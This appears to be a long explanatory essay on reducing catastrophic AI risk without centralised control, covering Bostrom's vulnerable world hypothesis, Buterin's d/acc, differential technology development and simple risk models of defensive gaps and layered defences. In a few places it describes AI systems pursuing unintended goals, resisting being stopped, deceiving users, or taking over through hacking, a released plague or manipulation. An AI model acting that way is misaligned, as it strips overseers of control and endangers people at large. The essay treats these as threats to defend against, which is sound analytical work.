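# Reducing catastrophic AI risk without centralised control: defensive technology, human augmentation and distributed power

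## Why preventing AI catastrophe can concentrate power

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation, including mass death and permanent loss of human control. The concern centres on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, and on superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many plans for reducing the risk rely on centralised control, in which one actor, or a few acting together, decides how people build and use the most powerful AI. Some critics of those plans accept that the risk is real but argue that centralised control can itself cause a catastrophe, so they look for protection that does not depend on it.

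### Two kinds of catastrophe

In one kind of AI catastrophe, people lose control of what AI does or how it is used. A system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist attempts to stop it, or a few of the many people with access to a capable model might use it to build a weapon. In the other kind, a few people, or the AI systems to which they have delegated the work, end up ruling everyone else.

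Rulers have so far needed many helpers, who can refuse to cooperate. Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worried in *My techno-optimism* that AI would remove that limit. OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let a ruling group of 500, or even a board of five, hold down a whole country. A dictator with a robot army could invade a neighbour within hours of losing his temper. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admitted he had largely missed the point that even dictators have needed some political consent to sustain a war, and that this need may disappear. Other writers have described a coup that a small group carries out with AI in place of soldiers and officials, an "intelligence curse" under which states stop investing in people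 whose work they no longer need, and a gradual disempowerment in which humans lose influence without anyone seizing it.

Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted people or organisations leaves fewer people able to misuse it, but gives those few an enormous advantage over everyone else. Sharing it widely removes that advantage, but also makes powerful AI available to people who want to do harm.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

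*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains how dangerous technology can become a reason for centralised control. The argument applies to all technology, including AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

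Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have discovered the same method. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but even one person in a million would amount to thousands of people worldwide.

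The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the world as it is now, states cannot reliably watch and stop every individual, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would wreck civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

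Easy mass destruction is only one way a world can be vulnerable. A technology could also give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, give millions of people a reason to do small harms that add up, or have a hidden flaw that causes an accident. AI plausibly fits more than one of these categories. Bostrom mentions the race to superintelligence, in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone who will take bigger risks.

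Stopping technology altogether to protect such a world is hardly realistic, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect. He reckons that where mass destruction is easy, halving the number of people who want to cause it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers it would take. The remaining options are policing that stops nearly every attack before it happens and global governance strong enough to bind states.

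To illustrate such policing, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP. A world authority would have to make sure that every state took part, since a fatal pandemic could start in a single country that declined to watch its citizens. The system might also have to exist in advance, because the time between a dangerous discovery and its first use could be days or hours, too short to build it.

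This remedy concentrates power because a government that can interrupt any preparation for mass murder can use the same equipment to interrupt preparations for a strike or an opposition rally. The scheme also depends on AI to watch billions of people at once, so whoever controls that AI can police them without relying on officers who might refuse an order. Bostrom lists many of the drawbacks himself. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology took hold, the regime might never permit an experiment that showed a better way. Even a system kept on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before such a system could operate, but leaves open how likely this is to work in practice.

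He also does not say whether the benefits outweigh these costs, so the paper stops short of calling for world surveillance. But its argument means that anyone who rejects surveillance has to propose another way to prevent catastrophe.

### What experts expect

A survey of specialists gives some idea of how the two kinds of catastrophe compare. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds of a Delphi survey between September and November 2025. In this method, experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts estimated severity only for those in their own field, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example,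 more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic norms, within five years.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific protections. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, whether the cause is misuse, an AI with the wrong goals or an accident.

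| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts who claimed the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

The estimates of 12% for dangerous capabilities and 11% for power centralisation should not be added together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one catastrophe happens, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

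The absolute probabilities are also somewhat doubtful. The panellists were risk specialists without a forecasting record, some had nominated themselves, and domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The threshold of a $100 billion loss is also far lower than Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15% of humanity. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Because the description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately brief, the experts may have pictured different policies.

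People who work on power centralisation and people who work on dangerous capabilities estimate roughly similar probabilities of catastrophe from their respective risks, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. Both groups expect the probability to stay above 10% even with sensible measures. One panellist called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

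The panel gave the main responsibility for nearly every risk to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and some panellists wanted action as far upstream as possible, so these findings are not an endorsement of decentralised solutions. The researchers also did not ask which mitigations work, so the study cannot show whether a measure that lowers one of these numbers would raise another.

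### d/acc

The best-known attempt to deal with both problems together is d/acc, Buterin's programme of decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He introduced it in the 2023 essay, written after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising technology and markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it.

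Buterin complained that too many plans for saving the world involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. He had also run nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls are weak evidence about people other than Buterin's followers, who, as Nielsen points out, tend to want alternatives to state-run currency.

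The theory behind d/acc concerns the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, claims an "inherent tie" between easy defence and free institutions. He expects decentralised and democratic government to do well where people can easily protect themselves, and a period of war of all against all, then rule by the strongest, where they cannot. His favourite example is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and difficult to invade. The tie is better read as a tendency than as a law, because his only examples are Switzerland and a few island states, and plenty of dictatorships have also been difficult to invade.

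Bostrom and Buterin disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection against it becomes affordable, and Buterin accepts that a world where attack is easy tends to produce a strongman. They differ mainly over how much to rely on good defences arriving in time.

Buterin explains why d/acc needs all of its parts by considering what would happen without each one. Without the defensive part, it becomes decentralised acceleration, which means building everything while making sure nobody owns it all. This may prevent a dictatorship by one faction. But if attack stays easier than defence, there is a constant risk of disaster, or of someone offering protection and then holding on to power permanently. It also doesn't protect humans as a whole if AIs become more powerful than they are.

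Without decentralisation, safety depends on central control, with Bostrom's freedom tag as the extreme case. Buterin replies that the danger often comes from the centre. His example is Covid-19, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures caused a lasting political backlash. The first claim is still disputed, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a central authority that is wrong about how a virus spreads is dangerous enough.

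Dropping acceleration means trying to slow technology down in general. Buterin thinks this would sacrifice huge benefits, and that in any world short of a totalitarian one, whoever cheated best would gain the advantage. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, as it has so far with nuclear proliferation, but does not accept that it can work forever.

Buterin (2026) has since made the same argument against people who share his fears. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he objects to Plan C, the writer Scott Alexander's name for a fallback in which safety-minded labs keep a lead over rivals and use it to pause and work on alignment (making AI act in line with human values). Buterin considers this functionally the same as an openly nationalist race, because both rest on the belief that the good guys should get there first. He says he has only medium confidence in all of this.

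Nielsen's more serious objection to d/acc concerns "recipes for ruin", technologies that could end civilisation and are trivial to make once somebody knows how. If such technologies exist, d/acc is a good start, but it does not explain how to avoid discovering them, and Nielsen suspects that ignorance is the only sensible protection. Bostrom likewise doubts that changing the order of inventions can help for long if destruction has a permanent advantage. In such a world, the case for centralised control is much harder to answer.

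### Four mechanisms

Four mechanisms might reduce catastrophic risk without putting one actor in control. The most direct is protective technology. Buterin considers three ways an AI might take over and suggests a defence against each. Better computer security could guard against hacking, better protection against disease could guard against a plague released by the AI, and better tools for judging information could help people resist manipulation.

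Augmentation means using technology to increase what people can do while they keep making the decisions. Its opposite, automation, means using technology to do a task without the person who used to do it. Tool AI, which carries out tasks under human direction and has no broad autonomy, suits augmentation best.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of the ability to modify it, from its first holders to others. The clearest case in AI is an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

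Some capabilities may be too dangerous to spread, but authority over them can be divided so that no single party can act alone. One way to do this is threshold control, which requires a set number of independent keyholders to consent to an action. Buterin proposes a version for industrial AI hardware that would allow a global pause, but he calls it a stopgap because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

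Spreading AI capabilities widely is safe only to the extent that defensive technology can withstand the attacks this makes possible. Dividing authority over AI gives people time to build those defences. Human augmentation keeps people able to run the defences and to judge what they are approving when they share that authority.

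## Differential technology development: changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development is the attempt to change the order in which people invent and install technologies, so that a defence exists when somebody first needs it. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the practice back to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by teaching threatened cities how to defend themselves.

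### From bans to timing

The name comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could wipe out humanity. People can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

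He did not offer this as an alternative to centralised control. In the same paper he argues that if a country refused to regulate a nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, other countries should pressure it and, as a last resort, use force. He also lists surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Buterin goes well beyond the original proposal in hoping that good defences can make such coercion unnecessary.

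Sandberg finds that bans tend to hold where a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people want it, or where a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret, where the rewards are large, or where many parties have a say. The US government could not contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, partly because governments can restrict access to the materials and key components. None of the bans he examines worked completely. AI shares features with both kinds of technology, since training a frontier model takes a huge data centre but copying the finished model takes only some storage.

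In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock is even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed certain kinds of reactor without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. And if the aim is to change when a technology arrives, a ban that fails after ten years has still delayed it by ten years.

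### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, turned Bostrom's suggestion into a principle for research policy. The principle is to change the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks from others. They define a risk-increasing technology as one that harms society either insidiously or through its potential to cause a catastrophe. The table lists their three classes of risk-reducing technology, with examples.

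| Class | What it does | Example outside AI | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a coal power station | Training that makes a model less likely to deceive its users |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus | Software that repairs security holes before an attacker's AI finds them |
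| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power instead of coal | A narrow system that predicts protein shapes, instead of an autonomous general-purpose researcher |

The classes differ in whose cooperation they need. Safety technology protects people only from systems whose developers install it and use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that need a code. Many in the military resented them, installation lagged for years, and according to one account that Sandberg cites, officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros. A substitute works only if users prefer it to the original. Defensive technology is the only class that works against people who will never cooperate, so a plan that avoids centralised control has to rely on it heavily.

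The boundaries between the three classes are not sharp. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, although carmakers build them into cars. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, renames the principle but keeps the same three classes.

### A simple model of the gap

A simple model with made-up numbers helps show the value of changing the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology becomes available some years before the defence against it is in place, and that during this gap harm occurs at a constant rate of h per year.

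Divide the gap into n short intervals of equal length. The chance of getting through one interval unharmed is about 1 − (h × gap)/n. The chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−h × gap) as the intervals get shorter. So:

chance of harm = 1 − exp(−h × gap)

If h is 2%, a ten-year gap gives an 18% chance of harm and a five-year gap gives 9.5%. The chance of harm falls by the same amount whether the defence is installed five years sooner or the danger is delayed by five years. Delaying both equally leaves the gap the same length, which is a reason to doubt that slowing all technology equally would make anyone safer in the long run.

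The value of shortening the gap depends on h. If attacks are easy enough and attackers numerous enough that h is 50% per year, cutting the gap from ten years to five lowers the chance of harm only from 99% to 92%, so the defence has to be ready in advance. An imperfect defence also leaves some risk after the gap closes. If it stops 90% of attacks when h is 2% per year, the remaining rate is 0.2% per year, and fifty years at that rate carry the same risk as five years with no defence.

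Now suppose AI makes invention five times as fast, but people still need five years to manufacture, install and adopt the defence. The dangerous technology, perhaps a piece of software or a published recipe, can be used without that delay.

| | Danger available | Defence invented | Defence in place | Gap | Chance of harm (h = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention at the old speed | Year 20 | Year 15 | Year 20 | None | 0% |
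| Invention five times as fast | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 8 | 4 years | 7.7% |
| The same, with installation in half the time | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 5.5 | 1.5 years | 3.0% |

At the old pace of invention, the defence had a five-year head start, just long enough for people to install it. Faster invention cuts the head start to one year, but installation still takes five.

Faster invention helps when the defence is invented after the danger. If it is invented ten years later and takes five years to install, the gap is 15 years. Inventing five times faster cuts the gap to seven years, because installation still takes five. Whether the defence is invented before or after the danger, the gap moves towards the installation time as invention gets faster. Once AI can design a defence in weeks, most of the remaining risk comes from slow manufacturing, limited budgets and people who postpone updates.

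Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because he thought it would shorten the "period of vulnerability" between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences. In the model, this works only if the defence would otherwise have come late, and the period can't be shorter than the time it takes to install the defence unless AI speeds up installation too. Nielsen adds that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he expects superintelligence to remove many of the bottlenecks in science and technology, for instance through robots that gather data faster than people can, but he also expects new bottlenecks to appear.

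Pauses can also be more useful in the model than the result about equal delays might suggest. If a pause in invention begins after the defence is invented but before the danger is, people can keep installing the defence during the pause. In the second row of the table, a four-year pause starting at the end of year 3 would eliminate the gap.

### Applying the principle

Anyone applying the principle has to forecast what a technology will do, decide whether it raises or lowers risk, find a way to change its timing, and later check whether the judgement was right.

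Forecasts of this kind have often been bad. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks foresight is more reliable when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one long before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. People who watched language models improve could foresee that the models would make scams easier.

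When classifying technologies, Sandberg favours those that act directly on the problem and have few knock-on effects. It also helps if people can agree on how to measure success and if engineers can improve something that already exists. By these standards, "AI" is too broad to classify, but a tool that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences is narrow enough.

The next step is to choose how to speed up or slow down a technology. Funders can give research grants. Governments can also buy a technology before it is competitive, which helps because products tend to get cheaper as companies make more of them. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings bring it down to roughly a tenth. Scientists can delay a danger by agreeing not to publish certain details. US secrecy orders on patents seem to have kept inventions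 out of the public domain, and they reduced follow-on work even after the government lifted them. Regulation affects researchers and companies, who mostly work in the open and want to stay within the law, more than it affects criminals.

Public measures matter most where the market fails to reward safety. Nielsen describes a "safety loop" that works well when customers suffer immediate and visible harm. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The loop works badly when harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia with CFCs, which were safer for customers but turned out to deplete the ozone layer. The loop is poorly suited to most catastrophic risks from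 AI.

Cutting support for research that looks dangerous is not always the best policy either. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models a choice between two competing research paths whose harms are uncertain. Gans finds that the best form of regulation depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits, and that there can be a reason to put more resources into the harmful path, contrary to the usual intuition that favours diversification.

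Speeding up defensive technology suits a decentralised world much better than holding back dangerous technology does, because such a world has many independent decision-makers. When any one actor can release a dangerous technology, adding actors makes it more likely that one of them will do so by mistake, even if they all mean well. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a release to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. Sandberg points out that the same effect is a blessing for beneficial projects. If each of 20 funders independently has only a 5% chance of recognising a good defensive project, the chance that at least one funds it is also 64%.

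Finally, Nielsen wants people from diverse backgrounds to review each judgement independently and to repeat the exercise regularly. He suggests that prediction markets might help, as might historical studies of which technologies had surprising effects. Sandbrink and colleagues call the procedure one lens for generating policy options and say it cannot replace broader governance of innovation.

### Foresight, dual use and safety work that backfires

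*Social Control of Technological Risks* starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British historian of science. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is usually too entrenched to change. Superintelligence may be the best example of how unreliable early judgements are. Bostrom wanted to speed it up in 2002, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now regard work on it as reducing risk. Nielsen wonders whether such judgements simply reflect what people are worried about at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

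One can reply that the dilemma is a matter of degree. Nielsen himself agrees that it is often reasonably clear whether existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, reduce risk. The original working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the principle can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects are known. This is a good answer for harms that build up gradually, but it doesn't help with a harm that is catastrophic the first time it occurs.

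An objection that is harder to answer is that most technologies are dual-use, meaning they can protect or harm. Nielsen gives five examples. A country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens mass killing, but its purpose is to deter the attack. A country with a missile shield may feel freer to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or let a government influence their thoughts. An army can use a vaccine offensively by immunising its own side and releasing the disease. Some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let one person alter the climate. Nielsen finds that people often tell him a given case is unambiguous, but they disagree about whether the technology is obviously defensive or obviously offensive.

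The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that the problem had no general solution, because useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs." Sandberg answers that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but disagree less about what would make it safer. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of designing technologies that work only when used for defence.

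In several of Nielsen's examples, the uncertainty is more about who has the technology than about what it does. A vaccine that everyone can get is hard to turn into a weapon, and a missile shield is most alarming when only one side has it. Wide access therefore removes part of the dual-use problem for some defensive technologies, and funders would do better to judge a technology together with the plan for distributing it. Wide access does not solve the problem for tools such as software that finds security holes, which attackers can use as soon as they have it.

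Nielsen also notices that differential development assumes the solution to problems caused by technology is more technology, which moves power towards the people who build it. A programme meant to prevent the concentration of power could therefore increase the influence of a technical elite, even if no single organisation is in charge.

The last objection, which is specific to AI, is that safety research can speed up capabilities, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. Nielsen, like many others, argues that some alignment and safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. AI companies reply that they can only make progress on alignment by building and aligning better systems. Nielsen accepts this for the narrow problem of aligning one company's system, but thinks the approach destabilises the wider world because it also leads to much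 more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

A safety project can bring forward both the safeguard and the danger, and it shrinks the gap between them only if the safeguard moves further. If the safeguard arrives three years sooner and the danger one year sooner, the gap shrinks by two years. If those numbers are swapped, the gap grows and the project is harmful, even if it was meant to improve safety. Some safeguards also can't be tested until the dangerous system exists, so delaying the system delays them too. Nobody has measured these shifts well enough to say in general whether safety projects shrink the gap. It is still reasonable to prefer work that does little to increase sales, such as tests for deception, over work that mainly makes a model more useful.

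### Is the order already fixed?

All of this assumes that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, reject this assumption in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely settled the future of civilisation, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now.

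They rely on two historical patterns: simultaneous discovery and convergence between isolated societies. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

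Barnett and colleagues also discuss nuclear power and human cloning, two technologies that seem to have been held back. They argue that opponents could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so its absence after one generation is little evidence that it can be prevented. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and they think AI that fully replaces human workers would offer them.

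Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers Barnett and colleagues point by point. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models aligned to individual users, so both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but that doesn't explain why they had no handcarts or wheelbarrows. Builders lost the knowledge of how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Many different body plans have survived evolution, although Barnett and colleagues cite the similar eyes of octopuses and vertebrates as evidence of convergence.

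Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people did steer never offered a decisive advantage. This charge is slightly too strong, since the position does rule out a society permanently giving up an overwhelming and immediate advantage. But the position is hard to test in practice, because people usually judge how decisive an advantage was after seeing whether anyone took it.

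Simultaneous discovery shows that once the prerequisites for an invention are in place, somebody soon makes it. It is little evidence about the order of two inventions with separate prerequisites, which is what differential development tries to change. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

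More importantly, Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating" a transformative technology may be possible, and differential development requires only a delay. In the gap model, the danger always arrives eventually, but a five-year delay at h = 2% still cuts the risk from 18% to 9.5%. One can therefore accept most of their historical account and still reject the claim that choices make no difference.

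Buterin (2025), in *Galaxy brain resistance*, rejects the step from "this will happen" to "we should hurry it along." He says inevitability arguments assume a market in which someone else immediately replaces anyone who stops, whereas in AI a few people and companies make so much of the progress that it would slow noticeably if one of them stopped. He also thinks people who make these arguments overlook the example that one refusal sets for others, as well as the options between full automation and closing the company, such as building tools that keep humans involved. His main point is that people usually appeal to inevitability after they have decided what to do, often for money or power.

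Buterin was responding to a short social media post. The longer Mechanize essay argues separately for hurrying because full automation would bring medical cures and great wealth. The suspicion about motives is fair, but a company can be both self-interested and right. Buterin's argument about scarce talent is stronger. Drago makes it too, and points out that Mechanize is recruiting. If the company needs more engineers to speed up automation it considers inevitable, it evidently believes that individual choices affect when automation arrives.

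### Where people did change the direction

The best historical case is renewable energy. Governments and researchers deliberately developed solar power as a substitute for fossil fuels before it could compete with them. They kept investing, at first because they worried that fossil fuels would run out and later because of pollution and climate change, until falling costs made solar power competitive. This took a long time, but the harm it was meant to limit built up slowly enough to allow for that.

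The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme show that a determined government can develop a technology faster. Sandberg thinks each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more, but he considers them poor models because both consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in a race against an enemy.

There is less evidence that restraint works. A United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and a 1977 convention prohibited hostile weather modification. Both bans have broadly held. But armies showed little interest in blinding lasers, and weather modification never worked well, so countries had much less reason to break these bans than they will have to break limits on AI.

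The closest parallel to d/acc is under way in cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in current use. Cryptographers foresaw this from a defining feature of quantum computers and designed encryption that should withstand them. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to deploy it before such a computer exists. The new encryption works without anyone's permission or any control over who builds quantum computers, but it protects only the systems whose owners have installed it.

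## Defence against many possible attackers, with pandemics as the example

A defence that each owner installs separately has to hold against everyone who might want to break it. So if powerful AI spreads, defences have to improve at least as fast as the number of possible attackers grows. Pandemics are a useful test case because one successful attack could harm the whole world, and people already have several kinds of protection against disease.

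### Risk as the number of actors grows

Suppose N people or groups have a dangerous capability. In a given year each has a chance p of trying to cause a catastrophe, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding. The chance that a particular actor causes a catastrophe that year is p × s, and the chance that it does not is 1 − ps. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them does is 1 − ps multiplied by itself N times. So:

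yearly risk = 1 − (1 − ps)^N

With 1,000 actors and p = 0.1%, there is one attempt per year on average. The yearly risk is then about 39% if half of all attempts succeed, and about 1% if 1% succeed. The table keeps p at 0.1% and varies the number of actors and the share of attempts that succeed.

| Actors | Expected attempts per year | Risk if s = 50% | Risk if s = 1% | Risk if s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
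| 1,000 | 1 | 39% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

While the risk of a successful attack is small, it is roughly N × p × s, where N is the number of possible attackers, p is the chance that each one tries, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If N grows tenfold, s must fall to a tenth of its previous value to keep the risk the same. Lowering p works just as well, and good defences may also lower p somewhat, since there is less reason to attack a society that would cope. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) base a whole plan for American biosecurity on this idea in *Deterrence by Resilience*. Resilience will not deter everyone, so s still matters.

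Reducing the number of actors to one does not remove the risk. A single ruler or company that alone controls the technology has some chance of using it catastrophically, and nobody else may be able to stop it. If that chance is 1% per year and success is certain, the risk is the same as with 1,000 actors who each have a 0.1% chance per year of attempting an attack and a 1% chance of succeeding if they try. Whether concentrating or spreading power is safer depends heavily on how good the defences are.

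Independence means that one actor's attempt, or its outcome, does not change the chances of the others. But attempts may come in waves, and one weakness may let all of them through. Suppose s = 50% because an untested defence is equally likely to stop every attempt or none. With 1,000 actors, the chance that anyone tries in the first year is 63%, so the risk that year is about 32%. This is lower than the 39% under independence, but if the defence turns out to be useless, the risk stays at 63% every year until somebody fixes it.

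The formula also treats p and s as unrelated. So far, most people with the skill to start a pandemic have not wanted to. An AI that gave that skill to the few people who do want to start one would raise the risk a lot, even if the population averages of p and s barely changed.

Defenders can reduce s by adding layers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) calculates the effect, with cyberattacks in mind. If an attempt has to get past n defences, and each fails independently with probability f, then s = f^n. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time let through about one attempt in 4,600, so the chance of any breach from five attempts is around 0.1%. By the same formula, about 25 such defences, two and a half times as many, would give the same protection against a million attempts, which is 200,000 times as many.

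This encouraging result depends on attackers not learning from failure. Lohn also considers defences that stay broken once somebody has got past them. The ten defences would then last about 13 attempts on average. Layers can still work if defenders catch attackers during their attempts and then repair the damage. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 tries to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each try. The chance of a breach is just under 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the tries needed or the detection rate lowers it to about one in a hundred million.

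The layers also have to fail independently. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if their faults are unrelated, but 10% of the time if the same fault disables both.

### When more investment helps the defender

An attacker's chance of success also changes when both sides put in more effort, which AI may make easier. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe a conflict with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Comparing F(10, 10) with F(100, 100) shows whether increasing both investments favours attack or defence.

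In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws, growth in both sides' resources helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because an invader can go round the wall. If it can afford the other half, the wall becomes far more valuable. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

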